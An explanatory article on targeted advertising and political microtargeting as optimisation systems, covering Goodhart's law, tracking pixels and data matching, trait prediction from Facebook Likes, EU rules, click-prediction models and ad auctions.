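# Targeted Advertising and Political Microtargeting as Early Systems for Optimising Human Decisions

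## What targeted advertising and political microtargeting are

Targeted advertising is the practice of showing different ads to different people based on data about them or what they are doing. Someone who types "running shoes" into a search engine sees ads for running shoes, while someone whose recent purchases suggest a new baby sees ads for prams. Political microtargeting applies similar methods to voters. Campaigns use data on individuals to choose whom to contact and which message to give them. Software now makes many of these choices by predicting how each person will respond. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore cite both practices as an early example of machines being used on a very large scale to change what people decide.

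Some definitions of microtargeting are broader than others. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius et al., 2018) describes the online form as collecting information about people and using it to show them targeted political ads. *Digital Microtargeting*, a guide from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, adds that the party first sorts voters into clusters and shows each ad only to the cluster it is meant for. In an example from openresearch.amsterdam, a Dutch research site, a nurse sees a promise about healthcare and a teacher sees one about schools. Microtargeting is older than the internet and does not require it. A campaign also microtargets when it sends a canvasser to one household but skips the next because its database rates the second as unwinnable.

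The buyer of influence may be a shoe company, a charity or a candidate. The seller is usually a platform, a company that sells access to its users' attention, such as Meta, Google or (now that ChatGPT carries ads) OpenAI. The person who sees the ad pays nothing for it and has no say in what the system is designed to achieve. She can scroll past, and her clicks and pauses affect what she sees next, but the system uses them as data about her, not as instructions from her.

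The buyer and the platform both help choose who sees an ad. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), a law on political advertising, separates their roles. "Targeting techniques" use personal data to address an ad only to certain people or to exclude certain people from it. "Ad-delivery techniques" are the automated methods that increase an ad's circulation, reach or visibility. For example, a campaign might ask for women over 50 in one region, and the platform's software would then choose which of those women see the ad. This second choice is usually called ad delivery, and each showing of one ad to one person is called an impression. According to the law's preamble, delivery algorithms are opaque to individuals, and their effect can differ from what the sponsor intended. The law has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission.

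### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

An optimisation system tries options, measures the results and shifts towards whichever option scores best. Suppose a shoe shop gives a platform three pictures for the same ad, and the platform shows each picture to 1,000 people. The first gets 10 clicks, the second 20 and the third 35, so the platform then shows the third to nearly everyone. Nobody has to work out why that picture did better, and the software needs no information about shoes.

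A system's objective is the quantity it is built to increase, in this case clicks. The shop, however, wants sales, and strictly only the sales it would not have made without the ad, which are the ad's incremental effect. Clicks serve as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for those sales because they arrive within seconds and a computer can count them. Many advertisers choose a closer proxy, the conversion, which is the action they are paying to obtain, such as a purchase, sign-up or donation. It is still a proxy because it also counts purchases by customers who had already decided to buy the shoes.

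Now suppose that the third picture won because it made the shoes look like a famous brand at a quarter of the usual price. People click, see what the shoes really are, and leave. The system has met its objective, but the shop has gained nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart first proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks had adopted certain monetary statistics as targets to control inflation. In most countries, the relationship between the statistic and inflation broke down once the central bank targeted the statistic.

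*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a cruder case from French-colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that they could breed and supply more tails.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes four mechanisms behind the law, using a list from the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest is regressional. The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting strongly for the proxy partly selects for luck and noise. A basketball coach who recruits on height alone will get tall players, who are better than average, but will miss some who are shorter and better. In the extremal version, strong optimisation reaches options unlike any in which people had observed the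 correlation, and the correlation may not hold there. This is harder to foresee because everything looks fine until the system gets strong enough. In the causal version, the proxy and the goal go together, but the proxy doesn't produce the goal. In the adversarial version, somebody else has a reason to game the measure, as the Hanoi rat catchers did.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse mathematically how badly optimising a measure can fail the goal it stands for. If the true goal is *G* and the measure is *M*, the discrepancy between them is *M* − *G*. A system that picks the options with the highest *M* will pick some because *G* is high and others because the discrepancy is large. The result depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If they are rare enough, a top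 score is still decent evidence of real value, but if the tail is long, the top of the ranking fills with options that are there because of the discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and prove that which form occurs depends on the tail.

Earlier formal work assumed that a goal and the discrepancy between it and its measure vary independently, which is seldom true in commerce. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the result. When the discrepancy has a heavy tail and the goal does not, the paper gives an example in which over-optimisation occurs.

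None of this settles which kind of discrepancy an advertising system faces, which we can only learn from data on people and ads. A long tail is at least plausible for clicks, because an ordinary picture of a shoe attracts a few idle taps, while a faked celebrity endorsement can attract a great many from people who will never be glad they tapped. The point about machine learning in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* also applies here. Training a model means adjusting it until some number improves, so the measure is necessarily the target.

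### From mailing lists to social media

Advertisers were sorting their customers long before they had computers. Aaron Montgomery Ward sent out his first mail-order catalogue from Chicago in 1872, and firms like his learned to keep lists of who had bought what, so they could write again to the people most likely to order. By the early twentieth century, mail advertisers were printing a code on each reply coupon so they could count the orders from each version of an ad. They were already repeating a loop of trying, measuring and adjusting, although each round took weeks and a clerk did the counting.

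In the 1970s the American company Claritas combined census figures with ZIP codes and sorted the country's neighbourhoods into 40 types, with names such as "Blue Blood Estates" and "Shotguns and Pickups". A luggage seller could then send mail only to the promising neighbourhoods. The method relied on neighbours being alike, which is true on average but often wrong for individual households.

Search engines made much of that guesswork unnecessary, because a person looking for luggage types that into the search box. In 1998 the search company GoTo.com began auctioning places in its results and charging advertisers only when somebody clicked. Google started selling ads beside its own results in 2000, and within two years it was also auctioning ads and charging by the click. A search ad needs very little data about the person, because it is matched mainly to the query.

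Social media users typed no queries, but they volunteered their ages, towns, friends and favourite bands, and from 2007 Facebook sold ads targeted by such details. In 2012 it began to let advertisers upload customer lists so that it could find the same people among its users. Soon afterwards, advertisers could choose an objective, such as purchases on their websites, and Facebook's software would find people likely to make them. Marketing departments had by then handed much of the choice of audience to an optimisation system.

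Political campaigns adopted the same methods, usually some years later. After Barry Goldwater lost the American presidential election of 1964, the conservative fundraiser Richard Viguerie copied by hand the names of more than 12,000 Goldwater donors from public records of campaign contributions. He used the list to start a direct-mail business that raised money for conservative causes for decades. But the list included only people who had already donated, so it was no help in reaching the millions of voters who had never given to any campaign.

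Voter scores filled that gap. Campaigns in the United States can get lists of registered voters that show which elections each person voted in, and a 2002 federal law required every state to keep its list in a single computer database. In 2004 George W. Bush's re-election campaign surveyed samples of voters, matched their answers to consumer data and used the patterns to predict the views of people it hadn't surveyed. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign scored individual voters on how likely they were to support him and how likely they were to vote. In 2012 his campaign added a score for how likely a person was to change their mind if contacted. Of the measures in this history, that score is the closest to what a campaign really wants to know, because it estimates the incremental effect of contacting someone.

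By 2016, political campaigns and shops were using the same Facebook software to deliver ads. A campaign could upload a list of voters as a shop uploads a list of customers, and Donald Trump's campaign relied heavily on Facebook ads to raise money and reach voters. The public learned of the practice mainly through Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the scandal, a penalty Meta will appeal (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

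### The size of the business and who profits

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took in $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. An average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Advertising brought in $63.06 billion (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Q3*), which is 97.6% of the total revenue, or about 19 cents a day per daily user. Each sale of attention brings in so little that no person could profitably spend time deciding on it, which is a large part of why software makes the decision.

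The world market is some way beyond a trillion dollars. WARC Media, a firm that tracks advertising budgets, forecast spending of $1.34 trillion for 2026, up 11.9%, in a press release that appeared as Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). That total covers all advertising, billboards included, so it overstates the targeted part. The forecast for the channels that lend themselves best to targeting looks like this:

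| Channel | Forecast spending, 2026 | Growth on 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | $394.6 billion | 21.3% |
| Search | $295.7 billion | 14.2% |
| Retail media (ads sold by shops, mostly on their own sites) | $202.1 billion | 14.3% |

Together they make up about two thirds of the world's advertising. WARC expects Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta to take 59.7% of all advertising spending outside China.

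A platform earns this money by predicting actions. If it can tell which few users in a thousand are likely to buy a tent this week, it can charge a tent maker far more to show an ad to one of them than to a random user. Revenue can then grow because the platform shows more ads or because it gets more for each one. Meta did both in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that impressions rose 10% and the average price per ad rose 14%. Multiplied together, these increases account for nearly all of the growth in ad revenue. Meta credited its AI systems with part of the improvement but did not quantify their share. A higher price per ad is weak evidence of better prediction, because prices also rise when more advertisers compete for the same people.

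The tent maker profits if the ads bring in more than they cost. This affects the platform's income only indirectly, because the platform earns money as long as the tent maker believes the ads work and keeps buying them.

A political campaign aims to win votes rather than make money, and under a secret ballot it never learns whether a given person voted its way. It therefore relies on proxies such as donations, sign-ups, survey answers and, where the records are open, turnout. What counts as success also depends on the country. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) notes that where turnout is low, campaigns put more effort into getting supporters to the polls than into persuading voters, and that advertisers make different choices in multiparty systems than in two-party contests.

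The preamble to the EU's regulation lists political consultancies, advertising agencies, "ad-tech" platforms, public relations firms, influencers and data brokers among the businesses that earn part of their income from political advertising. They are generally paid whether the candidate wins or loses, and a platform can sell to both sides of the same race. According to *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe*, parties have little bargaining power because they depend on these intermediaries to run a modern campaign. The cost also gives richer parties an advantage over poorer ones.

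## How a person becomes a profile

To predict who will buy a tent, a platform such as Facebook needs records of people who have bought one. Most people buy their tents elsewhere, so shops have to send their sales records to the platform, which then has to match each record to one of its users.

### From the shop to the platform

Suppose a woman buys a $100 tent on the website of a shop that advertises on Facebook. The shop has probably installed a tracking pixel. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman et al., 2024) describes this as a few lines of code, or an actual one-by-one-pixel image, that "fires" when a visitor does something such as buy a product. When she pays, the pixel makes her browser report the sale to Meta. In a shop's app, a bundle of Meta's code called a software development kit does the same job.

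The report includes several identifiers, which Meta's *Customer Information Parameters* lists for developers. One is a browser ID, a random number that the pixel keeps in a cookie (a small file in her browser). If she reached the shop by clicking a Meta ad, the report also includes a click ID. Her browser adds its internet address and a description of itself. A report from an app can include the phone's advertising identifier, a number that Apple's or Google's software assigns to it.

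The shop's server can send Meta a second report of the same sale. Meta's *Best Practices* recommends this partly because the pixel misses some sales when a connection drops or a page fails to load. Server reports can also cover sales made without a browser, and Meta's *Server Event Parameters* has codes for purchases by phone, by email and in a physical shop. Its sample report contains the word "Purchase", the time, an email address, the amount ($100) and a note that the buyer is a new customer. Both reports of the tent sale carry the same order number, so Meta can discard the duplicate.

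The email address is usually the most useful detail for connecting the sale to a person. The shop first puts it in a standard form, so that "John_Smith@gmail.com" becomes "john_smith@gmail.com". It then hashes the address, using a formula that turns any text into a fixed-length string. The same address always gives the same string, so Meta can hash its own users' addresses and look for a match. Nobody can run the formula backwards, so a stranger who intercepts the report cannot read the address, but hashing does not hide the customer from Meta. Meta rejects a report that gives only a gender, city, state and country, because those details could describe too many people.

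If the match succeeds, Meta stores the purchase against the woman's account. She can see which companies reported on her in her Facebook settings, under "Your activity off Meta technologies". The Markup's *Each Facebook User Is Monitored by Thousands of Companies, Study Indicates* (2024) describes a study in which Consumer Reports asked 709 volunteers to download three years of these records. On average, 2,230 companies had sent Meta data about each volunteer, and for some the number exceeded 7,000. The volunteers were probably more careful about privacy than most people, so the average may not hold for other users. The downloads are still valuable because outsiders can detect a pixel on a web page but have no other way to see the data one company's server sends to another's.

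### Customer lists, lookalikes and data brokers

A shop can also upload its whole customer list. According to Meta's *Audiences Overview*, the list may include names, email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and advertising identifiers. Once Meta has matched the entries to accounts, the shop can show those people an ad or exclude them from one.

The customer list can then serve as the seed for a lookalike audience, a group of people who resemble the shop's customers but may never have heard of the shop. Meta's *Lookalike Audiences* describes the procedure, which requires a seed of at least 100 people. Meta ranks the people in a chosen country by their similarity to the seed, and the advertiser chooses how much of the ranking to include, from the top 1% to the top 20%. In a country with 50 million users, the audience would contain between 500,000 and 10 million people. A larger audience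 resembles the seed less closely. Meta updates who is in the audience every three days while an ad is using it.

The advertiser does not have to say what tent buyers have in common, and the software may not pick the features a person would expect. Meta warns that a seed audience chosen for its gender or location may produce a lookalike audience that does not share that trait. Since September 2025, Meta has been blocking audiences that suggest a health condition, such as diabetes, or a financial status, such as high income.

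A company with no customer list to upload can buy data about strangers from a data broker, a firm that gathers information on people from many sources and sells it. The broker LiveRamp appeared in the records of 96% of the Consumer Reports volunteers. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery*, describe how brokers build audiences from browsing records. A broker places cookies through many websites and guesses what the person behind each cookie is like. Visits to make-up sites suggest a woman, and visits to retirement sites suggest someone older. The broker then sells ready-made audiences such as "males 25-35".

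### How well behaviour predicts traits

The best-known test of such guesses is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and Likes through an app. Many had also taken personality tests or answered surveys. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a person had liked something. They compressed the columns into 100 components, each a pattern of Likes that tend to go together. They then fitted a model to predict each trait from the components, and tested it on people whose data had not been used to fit it.

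The model distinguished African American from white users in 95% of cases, men from women in 93%, gay from straight men in 88% and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. It correctly identified whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21 in only 60% of cases.

Each of these percentages is the chance that the model ranks a pair correctly when given one person from each group, so guessing would score 50%. It is not the chance that the model is right about a single person. In this sample 4.3% of the men were gay, or 43 in every 1,000. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of straight men, which is roughly what a score of 88% allows. It would flag 34 gay men and 191 straight men, so about 85% of the men on its list would be straight. The list could still be useful to an advertiser, because it contains gay men at more than three times the rate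 in the sample. But in a country that punishes homosexuality, a man exposed by the list could be punished whether or not the model is right about him.

For traits that vary by degree, the study measured the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to new experience and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. Later work has found similar limits. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a review that put the correlations for the five main personality traits between 0.29 and 0.40. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used the Likes and posts of 2,623 Americans to predict their incomes, with a correlation of up to 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in income.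 Some advertisers have tried matching ads to predicted personality, but those predictions are rough.

People cannot easily prevent these guesses by hiding the obvious clues. In the study by Kosinski and colleagues, fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page or group. The model relied mostly on popular Likes that each revealed a little, such as "Britney Spears". Liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, although the two have no obvious connection.

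Commercial profiles were much less accurate. Neumann and colleagues bought audiences and checked how many people in them fitted the description. In their first test, six ad-buying services each ran a charity campaign in Australia aimed at men aged 25 to 54. In the other two tests, the researchers compared brokers' labels with what members of a survey panel had said about themselves. The table gives averages.

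| Audience | People who fitted | Expected from random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54, through buying services | 59% | 26.5% |
| Men aged 25–54, from brokers' labels alone | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Men | 42.3% | about 50% |
| People aged 18–24 | 10.7% | about 10% |
| People aged 35–44 | 32.0% | about 18% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

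The brokers did worse than a coin toss at identifying men. Part of the reason may be the benchmark, which describes the general population. If the panel had more women than men, a random guess would also have scored below 50%. Shared computers caused errors too. Accuracy for men was 37.2% in households with children and 51.4% in those without. The buying services did better, but they could also choose which websites to advertise on, so better data may not be the explanation. The researchers concluded that brokers' audiences often aren't worth their price, except for expensive ad placements.

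Neumann told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that many brokers' profiles in 2024 were no better than those the team had measured eight years earlier. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) tested 15 brokers and found that richer people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one.

A platform has two advantages over a broker. Its users log in, so it can follow one person across devices without relying on a cookie that a whole family may share. It also receives reports of what people bought, so it can predict purchases directly, without first having to assign each person the correct label, such as "male, 25–54".

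### What the data is worth to advertisers

Wernerfelt and colleagues measured the value of those purchase reports in an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in autumn 2021. It covered 70,909 live campaigns whose advertisers had asked Meta to find likely buyers. For each campaign, the researchers set aside 5% of the audience and budget to show ads to likely buyers as usual, and another 5% to show them to people likely to click. Meta can observe clicks without data from the shop. In both groups, the researchers withheld the ads from a random tenth of the people, then compared purchases with and without the ads to estimate how many customers the ads had added.

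With purchase reports, the median cost of an additional customer in the experiment was $38.16. Pursuing clicks instead of purchases would raise that cost by 31%, to $49.93, for a campaign with the median loss from switching. At those costs, $1,000 of advertising would bring in about 20 extra customers instead of 26. About 90% of the campaigns would have done worse with clicks, and small advertisers would have lost more than large ones.

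Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time, although the company had no right to block publication over the findings. The 31% applies to one advertiser who switches while the others do not. If all advertisers lost the data together, ad prices would change too, and we cannot tell from the experiment by how much. The 31% probably also understates the cost of losing all outside data, because the software in the click group could still use such data to predict who would click. The researchers did not measure the harm to the people tracked.

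### Attempts to cut the supply

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If someone taps "Ask App Not to Track", the phone withholds its advertising identifier from the app. Analysts cited by Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated that the big advertising platforms lost more than $140 billion in market value after the change. In February 2022 Meta told investors it expected the change to cost it about $10 billion that year. Meta's revenue fell slightly in 2022, although a weak economy and competition from TikTok probably contributed, and it grew again in 2023.

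Apple's prompt removed one way of matching people but left others. Meta could still record what its users did inside its own apps, and shops still had their customers' email addresses. If someone refuses tracking, Apple's rules also forbid the app to track them through a hashed email address, but the phone can only withhold its own identifier and can't detect what a shop's server later sends to Meta's.

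The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, bans ads on online platforms that use profiling based on sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, whatever the user's age. It also bans all ads based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is under 18. The ban on using sensitive data is hard to check from outside, because a model trained on purchases can exploit correlations like those Kosinski and colleagues found, and it doesn't need to store a label such as "gay" or "diabetic" to do so.

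A separate dispute concerns what adults can refuse. In November 2023 Meta gave its EU users a choice between paying a monthly fee for Facebook and Instagram without ads and consenting to personalised ads, which critics called "pay or consent". Under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms need consent to combine personal data across their services, and must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. The European Commission ruled in April 2025 that Meta's original choice broke this rule and fined it €200 million. Meta had by then added a free version with less personalised ads, which the Commission was still assessing. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would let EU users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission said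 it would then gather evidence on how many people took up the new option and what effect it had.

In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues tested the ban on profiling minors. In December 2025 they ran pairs of automated TikTok accounts that appeared to be in Germany. One account in each pair gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both showed the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming) by searching for such videos, watching them to the end and liking them. The accounts then scrolled for an hour a day for ten days. An AI model sorted the 7,095 videos they saw, and its labels for the type of ad matched human checkers' labels about 90% of the time.

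TikTok seemed to obey the law. The adult fitness account saw 301 ads that TikTok had been paid to show, while the younger one saw none. The adult gaming account saw 208 and the younger one saw 7. The younger beauty account saw more than the adult one, 21 compared with 6, but only one of the 21 was about beauty.

The gap comes from the DSA's definition of an advertisement, which covers only what somebody pays the platform to promote. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, TikTok receives nothing for promoting the video, so the ban does not apply. Such promotions, along with brands' posts about their own products, made up 237 of the 265 commercial videos that TikTok showed the three younger accounts, and most carried no label. Between 89% and 93% of them matched the account's interest. For minors' accounts with other interests, at most 6% of such videos were on that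 topic.

These figures come from only six new accounts, each with a single interest, so they are a rough guide to what real teenagers see. They also do not prove that brands targeted minors, because the adult accounts' promotions closely matched their interests too, and a feed that has learned to show someone beauty videos will include some that sell beauty products. But the result for a 16-year-old is much the same as if an advertiser had targeted her. Solarova and colleagues want the law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, and to extend the ban on profiling minors to everything that definition covers.

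Since 16 December 2025, Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI assistant, typed or spoken, to choose the posts and ads they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects to choose ads. The change did not apply at launch in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users can keep their chats out of ad selection only by not using the assistant. A chat can reveal more than a Like or a search, because people often explain why they want something, what they can afford and what is holding them back.

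## Predicting a response and choosing the ad

When a woman opens Instagram, Meta has less than a second to choose an ad for her. Its software finds the ads she is eligible to see, narrows them to a few thousand, and predicts how she would respond to each one. It then ranks them with a formula that combines the prediction with what each advertiser is willing to pay, and a pricing rule sets how much the winner is charged.

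### From millions of ads to a few thousand

An ad is eligible to be shown to a user if she belongs to the audience its advertiser chose, such as women over 30 in Ohio or a lookalike audience. More ads are eligible than before because many advertisers now let Meta's automated tools choose the audience. Advertisers are also making more ads. According to Meta, by late 2024 more than a million advertisers had used its generative AI tools to make over 15 million ads in a single month.

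A careful prediction for every eligible ad would take too long, so a quicker process called retrieval first picks out the promising ones. Meta's retrieval system, Andromeda, announced in December 2024, narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand. It arranges the ads in a tree, compares the person with large groups of ads, keeps the most promising groups, and repeats this with the smaller groups inside them until it reaches single ads. This way, it never has to examine most ads individually. Meta credits Andromeda with a 6% improvement in recall, which normally means the share of suitable ads that retrieval keeps, and an 8% improvement in ad quality on "selected segments".

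An ad that Andromeda drops cannot win, however well the woman would have responded to it. Since she never sees it, Meta also gets no response from her that could reveal the mistake.

### Predicting the response

For each remaining ad, the software estimates the probability that she will do what the advertiser is paying for, such as clicking or buying. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, described how Google did this for search ads. Because Google charged by the click, its income depended directly on these predictions. The core of the system was logistic regression, a standard way of turning many pieces of evidence into one probability:

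*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* describes the person, the ad or the situation, and is often 1 for yes or 0 for no. Each *w* is a weight, a number learned during training. The formula converts the total, *z*, into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose an ad for a tent starts with a *w*₀ of −7, which on its own gives a purchase probability of 0.09%. The woman visited the tent shop's website this week, which adds 1.5, but it is winter, which subtracts 0.3. Her total is −5.8, which gives a purchase probability of 0.3%.

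Training looks for the weights that give the lowest log loss, a penalty for each prediction once the outcome is known:

log loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if she buys and 0 if she does not. If the prediction is 0.3%, the penalty is about 5.8 when she buys and only 0.003 when she doesn't. If 1,000 impressions lead to three purchases, predicting 0.3% every time gives a total penalty of 20.4, while predicting 0.1% gives 21.7 and predicting 0.6% gives 21.3. The total is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency, so training a system this way tends to make its probabilities accurate, at least on average.

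Google's system adjusted its weights continually as new clicks came in. In the simplest version of this method, each impression moves the relevant weights in proportion to *y* − *p*, the outcome (1 for a purchase, 0 for none) minus the predicted probability. If the prediction is 0.3%, a purchase raises the weights by 0.997 units, and each impression without a purchase lowers them by 0.003. The increases and decreases balance when three people in 1,000 buy. McMahan and colleagues used a variant called FTRL-Proximal, which also keeps most weights at exactly zero so that the model uses less memory.

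Logistic regression adds up the separate effects of its inputs, so it misses the effects of combinations unless an engineer supplies them. For example, a visit to a tent shop might matter much more in May than in December. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes how Facebook's engineers handled this problem when the site had over 750 million daily users and more than a million active advertisers. They first ran each impression through decision trees, which use chains of yes-or-no questions to sort impressions into groups. Membership of each group then became an input *x* in a logistic regression. Using both methods together beat either one alone by more than 3%.

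### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match long-run outcomes. If it gives a set of impressions a 0.3% chance of leading to a purchase, about three in every 1,000 should do so. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) points out that ranking ads by their chance of a click doesn't require calibration. If a model doubled every probability, the order would stay the same. But calibration is needed to calculate how many clicks to expect, and an auction that multiplies probabilities by bids depends on that calculation. If the model doubled its predictions for video ads alone, they would beat some picture ads that were worth more.

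A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. A model that predicted the average response rate for everyone would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish campers from other people.

When a system chooses the ad with the highest of several thousand estimates, that estimate is likely to be too high, even if the predictions are right on average across all the candidates. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Training on the ads that won corrects some of the error.

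### The models Meta uses now

Until recently, Meta's prediction models relied on thousands of signals that engineers designed by hand, such as the number of outdoor-themed ads someone had clicked in a month. Such counts discard the order of events. A man who read three tent reviews and then bought a tent has the same totals as a man who bought the tent first, but only the second may be unhappy with his tent. Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) announced a move to models that train directly on the sequence of each person's actions, using methods borrowed from language software.

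The largest is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, which Meta (2025) describes as the industry's biggest foundation model for recommendations. A foundation model is a large general model that more specialised ones build on. GEM trains on what people do with ads and with ordinary posts. Engineers use its predictions to train hundreds of smaller models that work on particular parts of Facebook and Instagram. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a smaller model trains on them, so another component adjusts them to fit the latest results.

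GEM had trillions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, by August 2026, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). Most are stored in huge lookup tables and represent individual items, while billions more do the general calculation. In twelve months, Meta had quadrupled the computing used to train GEM. Its task had changed much less than its size, since it still predicted clicks and conversions.

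Meta keeps such models fast enough by doing part of the work in advance. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one model that summarises thousands of a person's past actions before she opens the app, and stores the result. When she arrives, a faster model combines the summary with her latest actions and the details of each ad. Another system, the Adaptive Ranking Model, analyses her history once per request rather than once per ad. According to Meta (2026), it has about a trillion parameters and returns results in roughly a tenth of a second.

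Meta reports these gains:

| Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | Conversions up 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed |
| Adaptive Ranking Model, on Instagram since late 2025 | Conversions up 3% and click rate up 5% for "targeted users" |
| Sequence models and related improvements, reported in August 2026 | Conversions up 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook; ad clicks up 3.5% on Facebook |

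The sequence models are part of GEM, so the rows probably overlap and we can't add them up. The figures also come from Meta and count all conversions, not only incremental ones. Even so, if ad revenue rose in step with conversions, a 3% gain would be worth about $1.9 billion a quarter, based on Meta's ad revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

Further gains look likely. Meta found that prediction improved by a roughly constant amount each time the computing was multiplied by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes more computing than the one before. Meta measured improvement by normalised entropy, which is a model's average log loss divided by the log loss from predicting the average rate for everyone. Its trillion-parameter models are therefore still evaluated using log loss, as were the much simpler models of 2013 and 2014.

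### Ranking the candidates

The ad with the highest "total value score" wins. Instagram's help page on machine learning lists the score's three ingredients: the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate (the *p* above) and the quality of the ad. An older Facebook document, *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, gives the arithmetic:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + user value

That guide calls the quality term "user value". The bid is what an advertiser will pay for the action it wants, so multiplying the bid by the action rate gives the expected value of one impression to that advertiser. Google uses similar inputs for display ads, which appear on other companies' websites. *About the Display Network ad auction* lists them as bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

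Suppose two ads are left in the auction for the woman's attention. Ad A is from a sofa shop that bids $40 per purchase, and ad B is from a tent shop that bids $10.

| | Ad A (sofa) | Ad B (tent) |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per purchase | $40 | $10 |
| Predicted purchase rate | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Bid × rate, per impression | $0.020 | $0.030 |
| Score after a $0.012 quality penalty on B | $0.020 | $0.018 |

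Without a quality penalty, the tent ad wins even though its bid is only a quarter of the sofa ad's. A thousand impressions should bring the tent shop three purchases, worth $30 in total, and the sofa shop half a purchase, worth $20. But if many people have been hiding the tent ad and Meta takes $0.012 off its score, the sofa ad wins.

### What the winner pays

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won. With no quality penalty, the tent ad has to beat a score of $0.020. At a purchase rate of 0.3%, a bid of $6.67 would match that score, so the tent shop pays $6.67 per purchase instead of $10. If the sofa ad wins because of the quality penalty, it has to beat $0.018, and the sofa shop pays $36 per purchase.

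The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 why this rule encourages honest bids. Suppose a purchase is worth $10 to the tent shop. Bidding $8 would not reduce the price it pays, because that depends on the sofa shop's score, but it would lose some auctions it could have won at a profit. If it bid $12, the only extra auctions it would win are those where the price is above $10, and it would lose money on them.

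Search pages have several places to sell at once. Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Online Advertisements with LLMs*, summarise the usual goal as choosing the arrangement of ads that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *b*ᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ

where *b*ᵢ is advertiser *i*'s bid per click, αᵢⱼ is the predicted click rate of its ad in position *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the ad gets that position and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the same bid-times-prediction calculation, added up over the whole page.

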